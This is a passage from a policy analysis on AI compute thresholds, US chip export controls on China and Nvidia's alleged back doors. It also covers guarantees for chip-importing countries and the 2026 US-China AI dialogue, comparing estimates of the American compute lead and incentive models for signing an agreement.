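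Export controls show that an agency can revise a technical measure fairly often. BIS changed its chip parameters a year after the first rule, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cites press reports from that time that further updates were expected at least annually. The EU's AI Act also allows changes to its threshold, but Ansari notes that it has no automatic formula for them. A treaty threshold would be even slower to change if every member had to agree. Negotiators could avoid this by letting a technical committee change the threshold within preset limits.

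Replacing FLOP with another measure may help, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. A limit on perplexity would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms, because perplexity measures the result instead of the compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

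Ivanov estimates this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov says it is "far from given" that the result applies to the leading closed models. International use would also require a shared set of test data that no developer had trained on, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own unpublished code.

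As its threshold falls, an agreement covers more people and becomes harder to enforce. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell to a third of its previous value each year would apply to clusters of 760 chips after a little more than three years. Ansari cites Puri's warning that simply lowering thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

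Revising the rules cannot undo the training of a model that was lawful under the old threshold, or recall chips that have already gone to unknown owners. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. Testing models just below the threshold would give a regulator some warning that the threshold was too high. But these tests can begin only after a model exists, so the threshold needs a safety margin from the start.

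## Do export controls make an international agreement easier or harder?

Export controls make an agreement easier to reach with countries that import their AI chips, but probably harder to reach with China. A country like Malaysia can get chips by accepting inspectors, whereas China is building its own chips and distrusts American ones. If the controls left China far enough behind, Beijing might have more reason to sign an agreement, but Washington would have less reason to sign one.

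### What the controls could buy

A government that withholds chips can later offer them in return for inspections. Belfield's plan would make this offer to any state that met an international standard. The offer would attract China only if Beijing wanted the chips and expected Washington to keep selling them. American policy has changed too often to encourage that expectation. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the export rules, and in July it let sales resume. It eased its policy on the faster H200 in January 2026, but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping that chip to China.

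Washington would also have to be willing to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power between the United States and China. They limit China's compute, while industrial policy and partnerships abroad increase America's. A government with that aim would find this trade hard to accept, because relaxing the controls would give up part of its lead.

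Supporters also argue that controls give the United States more time. In a 2026 piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and other developers who want to slow down AI think the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down too. Export controls can slow China without its consent, so Washington would not have to wait for a treaty.

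Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from six times China's total to 12 times. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest run, the lead in years is:

years ahead = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(5)

A sixfold gap corresponds to about 1.1 years and a twelvefold gap to about 1.5, so strict enforcement would gain roughly five months. Five months could matter a great deal if AI systems were about to start building their own successors, the possibility that worries Anthropic. But it is short compared with the five and a half years or more that chips with built-in compute counters would take to develop and spread.

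Controls also produce export records that could be used to start a chip registry. Inside China, however, they give owners a reason to hide chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. Even at two kilowatts a chip, that would be 750,000 chips. An agreement would need China to declare these chips, and their owners would be admitting that they got them in breach of American rules. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty, as tax authorities have done for people with undeclared offshore accounts.

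### The case that controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, which he called "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American computing power. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, says the US should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems, but that restricting the H20 went too far and sped up Chinese efforts to build a separate industry. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) adds that companies keep finding useful chips just below each new limit, which leads to further tightening.

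A separate Chinese industry would weaken verification as well as leverage. In 2019, TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in Taiwan, where an outside government could have asked for the production figures. Huawei now relies on Chinese factories, and inspectors can count the chips made there only if Beijing lets them in.

The November rule could have a similar effect on training. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train models in China and run them abroad. Malaysia could have admitted inspectors to a training cluster on its territory, but if the developer moves the training run to China, the inspectors need the Chinese government's permission.

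Supporters of controls reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* says China "already has the motive to close that gap". There is good reason to believe this, since Beijing had made semiconductor self-sufficiency a goal years before the controls of October 2022. But controls can strengthen that motive. Before them, Huawei had to compete for Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia chips, which usually performed better, whereas afterward it had customers with little choice.

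The two sides also disagree about the effect on American companies. ITIF argues that chip firms need sales abroad to pay for research, and notes that Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restriction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of 30 firms that found no harm to innovation. It also cites a second CSIS paper warning that Chinese firms are redesigning their products to avoid American parts and that controls could become less effective over time. The two CSIS findings are compatible, because a control can leave American research unharmed for several years while becoming less effective against China.

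### What the H200 sales show

When Washington allowed H200 sales, it created a rough test of how much China wanted American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, enough for four clusters like the one in Malaysia but less than a tenth of the 850,000 that the American cap might allow.

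China may still need American chips despite weak demand for the H200. The arrangement included a 25% tariff, which made the H200 less attractive. Until 19 November, Chinese companies could also rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers offered another source. The November rule restricts renting, which might have raised demand for the H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it. The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

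Chinese comments on the halt suggest that the remaining leverage is mostly over training. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, analysts say Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of the work of running finished models. One expects a long halt to speed up the switch to domestic chips. Another, Xiang Ligang, says the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. This admission is somewhat more credible because state media have an interest in stressing progress. It also supports the leverage argument, since most proposed agreements would limit training.

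### How many chips can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. This is more useful here than figures for single chips, because a developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, though this takes more power and networking. Feith says that even Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. China therefore needs better chips and many more of them.

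Figures for the whole Chinese chip industry can mislead. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses most of its capacity to make less advanced chips for products such as phones and cars. Tao reports that SMIC's total monthly capacity at the end of September was about 1.12 million wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. That figure is measured in eight-inch wafers and was up about 10% in a year. Xiang names the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, as a remaining bottleneck.

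Rhodium Group compares two American policies. Under the first, a transactional approach, Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. Under the second, Washington enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and also withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show how many times larger the compute installed in the United States would be than all the compute available to Chinese firms:

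| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead at either rate of Chinese growth. But the backfire argument is that strict enforcement causes the faster growth. If so, strict enforcement with fast growth should be compared with the transactional policy with slow growth, and the American lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases. Strict enforcement would then have gained nothing in relative compute, while much more of China's computing power would be on its own chips and less of it in American data centres with billing records.

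Nobody knows how strongly controls affect Chinese production. If the effect is small, the supporters are right about the lead. The Cipher Brief takes a middle view, that the controls gained time but also encouraged a Chinese industry independent of the West. The evidence so far fits that view best, because Huawei remains far behind Nvidia while China is investing to replace Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia and the alleged back doors

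On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks from "back doors" (hidden means of access or control) in the chip. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. It then published a longer statement opposing "kill switches" of any kind, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

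The agency published no evidence of a back door. It may have been worried about one, or it may have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. News organisations reported in August that officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Either motive would make an agreement harder. A chip that signs a statement of its location for an American export officer could use much the same hardware to sign a statement of its training compute for an international inspector. Once Chinese officials have publicly called location checks a threat, they would find it awkward to accept inspections that rely on similar hardware.

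Supporters of location checks can fairly reply that China would distrust American hardware even without export controls, as the United States distrusts Huawei's. That is why several verification designs use simple devices outside the chip that both sides build together. But export controls add a specific reason for suspicion, because the bills that would require location checks are meant to keep chips from China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects compute governance itself with American efforts to cut off Chinese firms. A Chinese official who shares this view may see even a neutral inspection plan as an extension of the export controls.

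If the United States wants China to accept verification hardware later, it should probably develop that hardware separately from export enforcement. Early demand for the hardware, which Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to create, would then have to come from another source.

### A larger lead changes both sides' reasons to sign

Petrie and colleagues' simple model can also show what happens when controls are too strict or too lax. It compares the existing balance of power, worth 1, with a race in which victory is worth 1.5 and catastrophe has a 10% chance. A state whose chance of winning is p can expect:

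p × 0.9 × 1.5

If the two countries are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of winning the race and can expect about 0.68 from racing, so both prefer an agreement. If strict controls raise America's chance to 85% and cut China's to 15%, China can expect only 0.20 from racing and should be willing to accept a fairly poor agreement. The United States can expect 1.15, so it prefers to race, and would sign only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 22%. If controls were so lax that China took a similar lead, China would refuse instead.

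The probabilities are only illustrative. The model treats the two countries' chances as fixed, but a Chinese government that expects its factories to catch up by 2030 may prefer to wait for a better offer. It also assumes that both governments value victory equally and agree on how likely they are to win. If each believes it is ahead, both may refuse to sign. Still, the model exposes a weakness in the leverage argument, which usually covers only China's reasons to sign. As controls get stronger, an agreement depends more on American leaders' fear of the technology itself.

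### What would persuade importing countries?

Countries that buy their chips abroad have different complaints. Malaysia, for example, doesn't threaten the American lead, but needs licences because chips might pass through it to China. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls can prevent useful applications in affected countries and concentrate power in those with access to compute. Belfield expects large importers without strict AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to "chafe" if their access shrinks. Chip importers are in a similar position to countries without nuclear weapons, which have long resented unequal duties. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promises its members a share in peaceful technology, while chip importers have no such promise.

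Dependence also extends to finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before Anthropic could supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter, on 26 June 2026, exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, and foreign users regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July. The interruption was short, but it showed governments planning public services around American models that Washington can cut off access by letter.

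A guarantee of supply would address this worry more directly than a larger quota. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for non-commercial reasons. AI chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile, so the equivalent would be a reserve of computing time. For instance, several supplier states could promise a country in good standing constant access to 20,000 current chips, spread across data centres in more than one country so that no single supplier could withdraw the whole reserve.

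Importers will also want some control over any off-switch. Suppose chips in Malaysia need a digital licence that must be renewed every few months, with signatures from any two of the United States, Malaysia and an international agency. The United States could not shut down a compliant data centre by itself, because Malaysia and the agency could still renew the licence, and Malaysia would need a second signature to keep a forbidden training run going. The cryptography for splitting a signature this way is well established, but chips that enforce such licences against a determined government still require research.

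Some countries may settle for less, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American security rules in return for chips. Poorer importers have less to offer Washington and may need to bargain as a group. They have few other suppliers for now, but if Chinese production grows quickly, they can choose between two, and neither may want to lose a customer by insisting on inspections. A supplier coalition that wants importers to accept inspectors therefore has reason to offer good terms soon.

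### US-China talks in 2026

The US and China had held official talks on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls that meeting a mismatch, with an American team of technical experts facing a delegation that included political and foreign-policy officials. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. This is the most significant result that *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes. Both took place while chip controls were in force, so the controls did not rule out every kind of agreement, though neither required China to admit an inspector.

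Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. At their Washington summit in September, they set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

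The US and Chinese announcements are almost identical, apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council on "AI", and both governments describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The passages setting up the dialogue and the channel do not mention training compute, chips or verification.

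The channel is still vague. The White House doesn't say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

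Some American officials want the talks to go no further. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That would seem to rule out an international inspectorate, though it might not rule out the two governments checking each other.

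On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, BIS announced its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Ministry of Commerce said it "firmly opposed" the rule and accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese and other foreign companies, but China did not cancel the summit.

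The Treasury had a leading role in both the rule and the incident channel, so Bessent could connect the two in a negotiation, although his department did not control export policy alone. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales, including a dispute between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Brookings lists the relationship between the dialogue and the chip controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle.

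Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports no breakthrough on chip controls or on China's supply of rare earths, which give Beijing its own leverage over American industry. Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should take part in any major military action involving AI. This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Verifying it would require access to military command systems, which is harder than counting chips.

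It is unclear whether the dialogue's next exchange, due in November, took place. The incident channel could still become useful for compute governance if the two governments agreed to use it to report large training runs as well as accidents. They would first need to agree on a common threshold, and China would need a domestic reporting rule.

By 5 December, the talks had produced no published commitment to declare training compute or admit inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts still unfinished. Washington may tighten export controls before then. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group. A week later the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten the rules again if it confirmed that some of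 the most advanced chips had reached China.
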